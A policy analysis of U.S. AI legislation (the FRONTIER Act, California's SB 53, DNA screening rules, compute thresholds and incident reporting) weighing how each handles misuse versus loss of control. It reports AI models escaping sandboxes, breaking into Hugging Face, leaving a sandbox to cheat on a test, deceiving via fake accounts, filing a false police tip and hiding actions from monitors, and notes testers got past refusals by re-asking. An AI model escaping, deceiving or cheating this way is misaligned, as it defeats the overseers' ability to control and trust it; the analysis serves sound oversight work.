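NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a screening policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), verify customers and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover private buyers who take no federal money.

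The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would extend screening to all companies that sell synthetic DNA or machines for making it to people in the United States. It would also help suppliers notice when a buyer splits a dangerous sequence into several harmless-looking orders. Inspectors posing as malicious customers would test suppliers at random, and a company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000 in damages.

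None of these rules mentions a model acting on its own, but they would still hinder one. The sequence check works the same whether the order comes from a terrorist or from an AI system. To pass the customer check, the system would need a stolen identity or a human helper. It couldn't easily avoid suppliers by taking over a laboratory's DNA-printing machine either. Under the White House policy, the machine must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from some limited offline use.

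An agent that orders supplies for a university laboratory is a harder case. The Senate bill would let suppliers offer faster review to institutions with a good record, and an agent using the university's account would benefit from that record. Stopping a dangerous order would then depend mostly on the sequence check, but CSIS expects list-based screening to miss future AI-designed sequences that don't resemble any known pathogen or toxin. This gap would help a runaway system as much as a terrorist.

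The overlap is also limited to biology. Screening does not stop a model from manipulating people, hacking or stealing, so it would not have protected the hospitals from either attack.

### A bill about misuse: the 2024 Act

Most of these remedies could be part of a broader law that also covered loss of control, but the bill that contained the checks on chip and cloud customers dealt only with misuse. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced it on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed about two weeks later when that Congress ended. Its findings describe threats from "bad actors", terrorists and hostile states. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to oversee chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats from frontier models, and the office could have blocked a model's release.

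The text never mentions loss of control. The closest it comes is its definition of red-teaming, which includes looking for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". That could describe a model that ignores its instructions, but the definition limits red-teaming to the same five threats. The required evaluation would have tested for uplift by comparing the model with a "baseline risk", meaning a person's ability to create one of these threats without the model. Another provision would have barred the office from requiring developers to use the evaluation to test for any other risk.

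If the bill had become law, officials alarmed by the escapes of 2026 could not have used the evaluation to find out whether a model was likely to escape. They could have written about the problem in the study of "unforeseen challenges and new risks" that the bill required within three years and at least every two years after that.

The office could arguably have blocked the release of a model that breaks into networks without being asked, because that is a "cyber" risk in any ordinary sense. But the bill defined deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so the office could not have blocked internal use. The bill also covered only models "accessible to users in the United States", so an unreleased agent might have fallen outside it completely, unless the company's own staff counted as users. For models it did cover, the bill's duty to protect the weights would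 have helped prevent both theft and a model copying itself.

### The case for narrow remedies

Supporters of narrow remedies can reasonably say that they are cheap, that inspectors can test them, and that they deal with a danger people have already demonstrated. Their best example is DNA screening. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting DNA screening, which the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped organise. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) calls screening one of the "least disruptive biosecurity measures available" and adds that support for it "does not depend on any particular view of AI", so a senator who thinks loss of control is science fiction could still vote for it. The range of signatories supports this claim, as it includes Sayash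 Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, and executives of companies that make synthetic DNA.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the policy's momentum to national security concerns in both parties, industry support and biosecurity incidents. Firms that already pay for screening have reason to support a rule for everyone, because it would remove their disadvantage against competitors that don't.

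Screening is also easy to measure. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030: more than 80% of providers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. An inspector can order a dangerous sequence under a false name and see whether the supplier refuses. No equally simple test shows whether a model will stay under control, particularly if the model can recognise tests.

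Scientists have rebuilt viruses from DNA, but the danger that AI adds is less clearly demonstrated. The signatories of the open letter describe the evidence on what AI means for present-day biological threats as "genuinely mixed", and they base their case partly on how fast AI is improving. Advocates of loss-of-control rules also argue from a trend, and since the summer they have been able to cite real incidents too, none of them catastrophic.

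These are strong reasons to pass a DNA screening law now, whatever happens to the broader bills. They do less to justify stopping there, because a danger is no smaller when its remedy is hard to test. Cotton and Klobuchar's bill describes screening as a "stopgap" while the government develops a fuller biosecurity strategy.

### Remedies for loss of control only

Some measures address loss of control but leave a gap on misuse. SAFE AI's proposed limits on automated AI research would do little to stop the man with the grudge, who can attack the hospitals with a model that is already on sale. Slower research might delay the next, more dangerous model, which would reduce both risks, but it wouldn't make existing models harder to misuse.

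Tests of whether a model resists being shut down have a similar limit, because a perfectly obedient model would pass them and would also obey an attacker. Restricting an agent's permissions is somewhat more useful, since it also limits the damage when someone hijacks the agent with hidden instructions. But it wouldn't stop a user who asks a chatbot for a hacking program and runs it himself.

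## Do compute thresholds catch the models that pose each risk?

A frontier AI law has to define which developers it covers. Most American laws and bills do this by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers above a set compute threshold have duties under the law, and those below it have few or none. The same threshold applies to both misuse and loss of control, but it protects against both only if the models that pose each risk are above it. The models that help attackers may not be the ones most likely to escape control.

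### Counting the operations

Language models learn from text broken into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A standard estimate of the compute, which Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

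For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

C = 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

That is about one sixteenth of the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, and a little under two-thirds of the European Union's 10^25 threshold. To reach 10^26 with the same number of parameters, the developer would need to train on about 238 trillion tokens.

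Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N counts only the parameters used. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion for each token. With its 36 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 4.8 × 10^24, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. Counting all 235 billion parameters would put the model well over the EU's threshold.

Training a model with 10^26 operations, the American threshold, would cost about $120 million to $560 million, compared with about $8 million to $35 million for the 70-billion-parameter model. These estimates use Epoch AI's assumptions that one common type of chip runs at 15% to 35% of its top speed during training and costs $1.50 to $3 an hour.

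The American texts add tests of a company's size.

| Rule | Compute line | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" models | 10^25 | None |
| SB 53, large developer | 10^26 | More than $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER (July text), any frontier developer | 10^26 | None |
| FRONTIER, large developer | 10^26 | Over 36 months, more than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
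| FRONTIER, very large developer | 10^26 | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |

Most of SB 53's requirements apply only to companies that pass both tests (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Under FRONTIER, every frontier developer would have to produce transparency and incident reports. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit. Very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess how a developer handles catastrophic risk.

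There is no agreed compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four proposals for international agreements. Their thresholds for licensing or monitoring training range from 10^22 to 10^25 operations, and their thresholds for prohibiting it range from 10^24 to 10^27.

### The argument over a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that compute correlates with capability, that developers can calculate it before training starts, and that outsiders can verify it. Because they accepted that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, they proposed using it only as a first filter to identify models that deserve scrutiny. Tests would then determine what safeguards each model needs.

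The early timing is especially useful against loss of control, which can happen before a model's release. FRONTIER would apply to any company that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, even if it never releases one.

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, his main objection was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. The same year, the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and that fixed thresholds were "shortsighted" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

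A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. He may have signed this one because it requires much less of companies, so a badly placed threshold burdens them less. According to the California State Assembly, legislators also narrowed the bill before passing it, raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and dropping models below the compute threshold.

### Capable models under the line

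More recent data mostly support the critics on how well compute predicts capability. The table gives Epoch AI's compute estimates and the models' scores on its index of general capability. For scale, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by about 8 points.

| Model | Version released | Weights | Training compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 122 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
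| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 did about as well as Grok 4 with roughly one eighty-sixth of the compute. The estimate of Grok 4's compute is speculative, but even if it is five times too high, K2.5 used about one seventeenth as much. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship at the time, may have been below the American compute threshold.

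Epoch AI estimates that eight open-weight models released between May 2025 and January 2026 each used between 4.0 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, so neither the EU threshold nor the American one would have covered them. It gives no estimates for later models such as GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6, which may have crossed the EU threshold.

These models are not far behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average gap since January at 4 months. *How far behind are open models?* estimates 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 on private ones. The private figure may be the better guide, because developers can't have trained their models on questions they have never seen. In hacking, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. In October,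 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at 6 to 7 months.

A compute threshold can therefore catch the first model with a dangerous new skill, giving everyone else perhaps half a year's warning before an open model has it. AISI describes this period as time for defenders to prepare. This period may be longer for the most recent jump in hacking ability, since AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

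### Misuse of small and open models

The clearest documented case is LAMEHUG, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported in July 2025. CERT-UA linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. On an infected machine, LAMEHUG sent plain-language requests to Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, then ran the commands the model returned for collecting system details and finding documents.

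The 6ND formula gives about 4.6 × 10^24 operations for that model, too few to meet any threshold in the table. Alibaba itself was large enough to be covered, since its revenue is far above $500 million.

However, a competent programmer could have written the same commands, so the uplift was probably small. A law about catastrophic risk can reasonably ignore a model that does this. It would be more worrying if an open model found and exploited flaws that few people could exploit without it, and research suggests this is now possible. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes, which users had not yet received, into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. This was an experiment, but criminals can download the same model.

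Refusal training did little to stop AISI's testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Keeping a model closed does not prevent misuse either. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's Claude Code tool in attacks on about 30 organisations. Outsiders can't tell whether a compute threshold would have covered the model involved. Epoch AI lists the training compute of the Claude models released that summer as unknown.

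### How capability escapes the count

Part of the problem is that methods improve, so the models that fall below a fixed compute threshold become more capable every year. By Epoch AI's figures, gpt-oss-120b used less than a quarter of GPT-4's compute and scored 19 points higher.

Developers can also use distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher". The student acquires much of the teacher's ability, but its own training run may be far below the threshold. FRONTIER counts the original run and any later modifications that the developer makes to an existing model. A student is a new model, and the bill doesn't mention the compute used to train its teacher. A company could use 10^27 operations to train a teacher it never releases, then sell a student that took 10^24. The law would still cover that company because of the teacher, but it wouldn't cover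 a competitor that trained the student on a teacher's public answers.

Training compute also leaves out inference, the computation a model uses when it runs. A model may solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or picks the best of many attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that extra inference may let a developer reach a capability with 10^24 training operations instead of 10^26, and finds that no existing threshold regime attaches duties to inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes counting both as a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. This would be hard to apply to a released model, because the developer doesn't know how long a customer will let it run. Some proposed international agreements limit the speed of the computers instead, which would cover both training and inference.

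The inference gap probably matters more for loss of control than for misuse. An attacker has to pay for long runs, whereas an AI company already owns the chips and can run thousands of copies of an internal agent continuously. But an agent that escapes to a few stolen machines would lose most of this advantage.

Compute thresholds also miss biological models. Evo 2, a 2025 model for reading and designing DNA, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion nucleotides. Its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, roughly one forty-fifth of the American threshold. A much larger successor might not be covered either, because FRONTIER applies only to models with broad training data, general output and a wide range of tasks. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2's training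 used more than 20 times that amount, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. This gap matters almost entirely for misuse, because a model that only completes DNA sequences can't plan an escape, although a general-purpose agent could use one as a tool.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, raises the question of who is responsible for the resulting model. It typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Under SB 1047, the original developer remained responsible if someone spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* explains. Supporters of open models disliked such rules. The AI scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the bill would "shackle open-source development", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

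FRONTIER is less clear about fine-tuned models. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it into an agent that pursues its tasks more persistently. The bill adds the compute from the original run to the start-up's own, so the new model is a frontier model. But the start-up used only a tiny part of that compute, and its lawyers would say it had not "trained" a frontier model. If they were right, nobody would have to check how the fine-tuning had changed the agent's propensities.

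### A threshold that officials can only raise

Because methods keep improving, someone has to be able to adjust the thresholds. Section 3(f) of the U.S. House of Representatives text from July gives this job to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create. The Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but may not lower any of them.

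That limit conflicts with the rest of the section. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level that best captures the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given skill every year. A skill that took 10^26 operations when the bill passed would take 2.5 × 10^25, a quarter of the threshold, two years later, when the first review was due. If the review found dangerous models at that level, the Under Secretary could respond only by asking Congress to amend the law.

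There are reasons to want the threshold to rise. As chips get cheaper, more models will cross any fixed line, including ordinary ones that no longer worry anybody. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Defences can also improve, so a skill that is dangerous today may be harmless in three years. Congress might also reasonably insist that only it can extend heavy duties to new companies.

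But raising the compute threshold could seriously weaken safeguards against loss of control. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains why developers held back from training runs of 10^27 operations. One such run would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Companies have bought many more chips since, but if they still prefer to use them for inference, raising the threshold to 10^27 could exempt some of the most capable agents in the world.

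In California, changes to the threshold are up to the legislature. The state's technology department reviews the law's definitions every year and recommends updates, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), so it could recommend a lower threshold. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, but legislators removed that power. The EU's AI Act is more flexible, because the European Commission can amend the threshold and can designate a model below it that has equivalent capabilities. The power to designate individual models would suit open-weight models well, since officials could add one dangerous model without burdening every developer of the same size.

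Another option is to define frontier models by what they can do. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would do this, and would include systems that combine several models, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Such a definition doesn't go out of date when training gets cheaper. But nobody knows whether it covers a model until someone tests the model, whereas a developer can count operations in advance. A law could require developers to test any model above a compute threshold, then impose further requirements if the tests show that the model meets the capability definition.

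### Does loss of control track scale?

Compute probably predicts loss of control better than it predicts misuse, because a human attacker can supply whatever the model lacks. Someone with a grudge, for example, may already have a target and plenty of patience, and need the model only to write a program. An AI agent acting alone has to plan, get past obstacles, avoid notice and keep going for days, and a single missing ability could stop it. If the largest models are the first to have all these abilities, a compute threshold should catch them more reliably than it catches models that are useful to an attacker.

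AISI's tests provide some weak support. On 70 narrow hacking tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older, so it was further behind when it had to work alone for a long time. But AISI had fewer tests of this kind and treats them as weaker evidence. It also couldn't tell whether models got stuck because they were poor at hacking or poor at planning. And it compared models by release date, not by compute.

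A model's propensity to misbehave doesn't seem to depend on scale in the same way. The false police tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and the open-weight Kimi K3 left its sandbox to cheat on a test. Larger models can still do more damage when they misbehave.

Opportunity depends mostly on what the company lets the model do. A model below the compute threshold that can launch training runs and change the company's code may be more dangerous than a much larger chatbot with no tools. Compute is therefore a reasonable guide to only one of the three conditions for loss of control, and a threshold for models can miss the places where the other two are most likely to occur together.

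### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a way around this problem in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would apply the law to the companies that do the most advanced AI development, which regulators could identify by their research and development spending, and the law would cover everything those companies do. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for a minority of the computing that AI companies pay for in research and development, so a rule about those runs misses most of that computing. A company-wide rule could cover internal agents, distilled models and heavy use of inference, whatever the size of any one training run.

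A rule that covers only large developers suits loss of control well, since the developer controls the tools, permissions and monitoring. It is less effective against misuse of open models, because it would not cover a small laboratory that releases a dangerous model or anyone who fine-tunes the model afterwards. Any size test also creates what critics of SB 53 call a regulatory cliff, as Brookings reports, and companies just below the threshold have a reason to stay there.

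FRONTIER's spending tiers resemble entity-based regulation, but they apply only to companies that have crossed the compute threshold, and even then a company's safety framework has to cover only its frontier models. If OpenAI trained an agent with 6.6 × 10^25 operations, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, the framework could leave that agent out, no matter how many copies the company ran or what they had permission to do.

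The revenue tests are a poor fit for loss of control too. A laboratory could raise $8 billion from investors, spend it all on an agent that does AI research, and have no revenue because it sells nothing. Under FRONTIER, it would have to file transparency and incident reports, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or an audit, because a developer counts as "large" only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. Revenue is a rough measure of how many customers might misuse a model, but an agent can escape from a company that has no customers. Dropping the revenue test would put this laboratory in the "large" tier and, once it had spent $10 billion, in the top tier.

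## Do incident reports and whistleblower protections bring both risks to light?

Officials can't act on a danger they haven't heard of, and outsiders see very little of what happens inside an AI company. Incident reporting requires the company to tell the authorities when something goes wrong, and whistleblower protection lets its staff tell them if the company doesn't. Under FRONTIER, even a laboratory that sells nothing would have to report incidents once it began training a model above the compute threshold.

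### What counts as an incident

California's SB 53 and the July text of FRONTIER define a "critical safety incident" with the same four triggers, which differ in how much harm must occur before an event qualifies.

| Trigger | SB 53 | FRONTIER, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to the model's weights, changes them or removes them without authority | Only if this results in death or bodily injury | No harm needed |
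| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Harm needed | Harm needed |
| Loss of control of the model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | No harm needed |
| The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No harm needed | No harm needed |

Under SB 53, a developer whose model escaped onto the internet and spread to a thousand machines would not have to report the loss of control until somebody was hurt. New York's RAISE Act also requires actual harm. FRONTIER would require a report of the escape itself, when there might still be time to act.

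FRONTIER's weights trigger covers both misuse and loss of control because it doesn't depend on who took the weights. It applies to a thief, a dishonest employee or a model that copies itself. It also applies to unauthorised changes, such as an agent tampering with its successor's weights.

The deception trigger in the U.S. House of Representatives text applies only when a model deceives "its frontier developer", outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It would not have applied when Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts during the UK AI Security Institute's July test, because the model was deceiving the maintainer of a software project rather than its developer. The exception for tests is sensible, since a developer that looks for deception shouldn't have to file a report every time it finds some. But a developer could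 stretch the exception by describing much of its internal work as testing.

None of the four triggers specifically covers an ordinary customer's use of a model to hurt people. Such misuse is reportable only if it causes catastrophic harm or involves unauthorised access to the weights.

### Four events under the two texts

The two attacks on the hospital group illustrate the gap. Suppose each attack killed two patients. In one, the man with the grudge used an AI system to write his hacking program. In the other, an unreleased agent broke in to get more computing power. The table adds two real incidents from 2026.

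| Event | Reportable under SB 53? | Reportable under FRONTIER's July text? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model breaks into Hugging Face | Probably not | Probably, if the model is above the compute threshold |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends the police a false tip | No | Probably not |
| The man attacks the hospitals and two patients die | No | No |
| The agent attacks the hospitals and two patients die | Yes | Yes |

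Nobody was injured in the Hugging Face break-in, and the reported damage was far below $1 billion. Only SB 53's deception trigger could apply, and breaking out of a sandbox doesn't necessarily involve deceiving anyone.

Under FRONTIER, the break-in looks like loss of control, but OpenAI's lawyers would have two arguments. They could say that the model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which is possible, since Epoch AI's estimate for the earlier GPT-5 was below that threshold. They could also say that OpenAI never lost the ability to switch the model off, and a court might accept this because the bill doesn't define "loss of control".

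Hugging Face described the intrusion publicly five days before OpenAI gave its own account. If the duty did apply, and OpenAI already knew what had happened when Hugging Face did so, a 72-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to report to the government at least two days before it gave its public account.

Reporting an incident doesn't keep a model contained, however. Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, responded to the incident by pushing for new language on containment (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

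The false police tip probably falls outside both texts because Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold. Even for a larger model, a single false tip would be a weak example of loss of control.

The hospital attacks cause the same deaths by the same method, but the developer has to report only the one that nobody asked the model to carry out. Most of the obvious AI remedies cover misuse better than loss of control, while these definitions do the opposite. FRONTIER would require a report when a model escapes and does no damage, but not when a customer uses a model to kill two people.

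This has some logic, since a hospital that is attacked will call the police, whereas an escaped agent may have no victim who notices. But the police might never learn that the attacker had used an AI system, and the developer may have the only record of what the system told him. Legislators could address this by adding a fifth trigger for cases where a developer has good reason to believe that its model materially helped a user to kill or seriously injure someone, or to attempt a mass-casualty attack.

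### Deadlines and recipients

| Law or bill | Who receives the report | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | The director of CAISI | 15 days |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | The Secretary of Commerce | 7 days |
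| FRONTIER, July text | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | 72 hours |

Illinois's SB 315 is similar to the California and New York laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but is the only one of the three that requires third-party audits. An auditor might find an incident that the company had missed or had filed under another name.

Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June, about a month before he co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act. The reporting bill would cover dangerous capabilities and security breaches as well as safety incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Reporting dangerous capabilities is useful for both misuse and loss of control, because a model that can break into hospitals is dangerous whether a criminal directs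 it or it acts on its own. The Commerce Department would have to pass the most serious incidents on to congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours.

Trahan's November revision of FRONTIER would not override stronger state laws, so a developer might have to report the same event to the federal government and to one or more states. The July text would instead have let state attorneys general opt in to receive the federal reports.

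For incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, SB 53 and FRONTIER shorten the deadline to 24 hours. FRONTIER sends these urgent reports to a law enforcement agency. That makes sense if a terrorist is about to release a pathogen, but the police can do little about an escaped model, and the bill gives its emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce. The 72-hour duty to tell the Under Secretary applies "except as provided in" the paragraph on imminent risk, so a developer could argue that it has to tell only the police in the most urgent cases. The sponsors probably didn't intend this, and they could fix it by requiring both reports within 24 hours.

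The penalties differ too. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report, but its fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large developers, as the law firm O'Melveny notes. A laboratory with little revenue must report but faces no fine if it doesn't. FRONTIER's penalty applies to frontier developers of any size and counts each day as a separate violation, so a report ten days late could bring a fine of up to $10 million.

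### What a report contains

A FRONTIER report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The Under Secretary could require more by regulation but doesn't have to. SB 53 also requires a short, plain description of what happened.

Officials would usually need much more than this. After an escape, they would want to know what the model was trying to do, which tools it had, whether copies were still running, and whether other companies' models might do the same. After misuse, they would want to know how the user got past the safeguards. A standard form with separate questions for each kind of incident would add little work for developers.

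FRONTIER bans knowingly false statements only in the transparency reports that accompany a model's release, not in incident reports. A general federal law makes it a crime to lie knowingly and wilfully to the government about something important. Developers therefore couldn't legally invent an account of an incident, but they could still describe an escape in the mildest terms.

The bill's reporting section gives the Under Secretary no power to demand logs or question engineers after an incident. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a November proposal that might help. A board that could examine an incident in depth would be useful for both misuse and loss of control, provided its remit didn't require proof of a human attacker.

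Under the July design described in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the Under Secretary who received incident reports would also license and oversee the IVOs that assess the largest developers. One advantage is that if an IVO had approved a company's monitoring a month before an agent escaped, the same official would have both the approval and the incident report.

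### What developers don't see

A developer can report only what it notices. The company behind a closed model can read conversations and look for signs of an attack, which is how Anthropic could describe a suspected Chinese state campaign in 2025. The developer of an open-weight model may learn nothing, and the discovery may fall to outsiders, as when Ukraine's computer emergency team found that the LAMEHUG malware was using one of Alibaba's models. The weights trigger doesn't help with open-weight models either, because anyone who downloads published weights has permission to do so.

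Victims and security researchers may know more than the developer. California lets members of the public submit reports through the same portal as companies, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. FRONTIER would also accept reports from the public. But under both texts, officials must review developers' reports and only "may" review those from the public. Officials can therefore ignore the main source of information about downloaded models. The rules could at least require them to read reports from hospitals, infrastructure operators and recognised security researchers.

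Loss of control is hard to see for a different reason. The developer has access to everything the model did, but it may be running thousands of agents and reading few of the logs. In some cases the model may be hiding what it does. When staff do find something, they have to decide how to classify it. Anthropic's four break-ins involved a misconfigured test, and a company that wanted to avoid a report could have stopped at that explanation. Anthropic also examined the models' behaviour and disclosed that it was misaligned.

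Legislators could reduce this discretion by defining loss of control in terms of observable events. For example, the law could require a report whenever a model takes an unauthorised action on a computer outside the environment its developer set. The company would then have to report a break-in during a test even if it blamed a misconfiguration.

The deadlines also favor companies that don't look for incidents. SB 53's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. FRONTIER's 72 hours start when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. FRONTIER's rule is stricter, since a company that knows the facts can't delay by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion. But neither deadline starts while the evidence sits in a log that nobody has read, so a company that monitors its agents carefully will have more to report than a careless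 competitor.

A "should have known" duty would deal with this. American product safety rules already treat a manufacturer as knowing what it would have known if it had taken due care. An AI law could do the same, so that a developer's report would count as late if reasonable monitoring would have revealed the escape two months earlier. Regulators would have to define reasonable monitoring first, and a small laboratory might need simpler standards. The duty would improve reporting of loss of control more than of misuse, because a developer cannot monitor a model running on someone else's computer.

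### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, such as an agent that tries to copy its weights and fails because the network connection drops. Near misses are useful because they reveal a weakness before it causes serious harm.

FRONTIER covers some near misses in which a model acts on its own, such as a harmless escape. The deception trigger probably also covers failed attempts, because it applies when a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert controls and doesn't explicitly require the model to succeed. A failed attempt to take the weights would probably not count unless it involved such deception or unauthorised access.

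Incident reporting leaves out almost all near misses in misuse. If a filter stopped a customer just before they got instructions for making a nerve agent, the developer could close the account and tell nobody, and the customer could then open an account with another company. A duty to report credible attempts at mass-casualty attacks would let the authorities warn other developers, though it would also put some innocent chemists and novelists under suspicion. The duty would need a high threshold for reporting and strict limits on how officials used customers' names.

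Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months under both SB 53 and FRONTIER. These summaries may reveal some near misses. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying Cal OES in writing, while FRONTIER requires the Under Secretary to agree. The duty is useful for addressing loss of control because it applies even when nothing has visibly gone wrong. But the summaries cover only the company's own assessments, so they can leave out whatever the company didn't think worth assessing.

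### Confidentiality

Both texts keep incident reports confidential. FRONTIER restricts access to officials with a specific need to know. This protects companies' secrets and keeps attackers from reading about a weakness before the developer has fixed it.

When a report to the federal government is confidential, other developers don't learn from it. Some of the summer's break-ins might not have happened if the other developers had quickly learned about the first company's experience. The government could send them a short warning describing the fault without naming the company, much as it already warns businesses about software flaws.

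The public gets much less information, and gets it later. Cal OES must begin issuing annual, anonymised reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Until the first one appears, nobody outside the state government can tell how many incidents, if any, companies have reported. Two of SB 53's four triggers require an injury and another requires catastrophic harm, so models could misbehave often even if companies reported very few incidents. FRONTIER's first annual report to Congress would be due a year later, in January 2028.

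Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) treat SB 53 in *Trust but Verify* as a way to produce evidence for later laws. They expect incidents to become more frequent and consequential, and say California will need to make sure it receives enough information about the serious ones. The injury conditions make that harder by excluding most of what the state could have learned in 2026.

### The objection that officials will drown in reports

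Developers can fairly object that a broad duty would produce more reports than anyone could use. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a day, and in one of every 100,000 the agent takes a small step outside its permissions. The company would have 10 events to report a day, or 3,650 a year. FRONTIER would require the Under Secretary to review every report, and the threat of a $1 million daily penalty would encourage companies to report anything doubtful. A report about an agent still running outside its developer's control might be delayed by thousands of reports about minor events, such as an agent opening the wrong folder.

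Moran's bill tries to avoid unnecessary burdens by having the Commerce Department consult developers and other experts when it sets the reporting thresholds. But companies could push for thresholds that exclude most of their own incidents.

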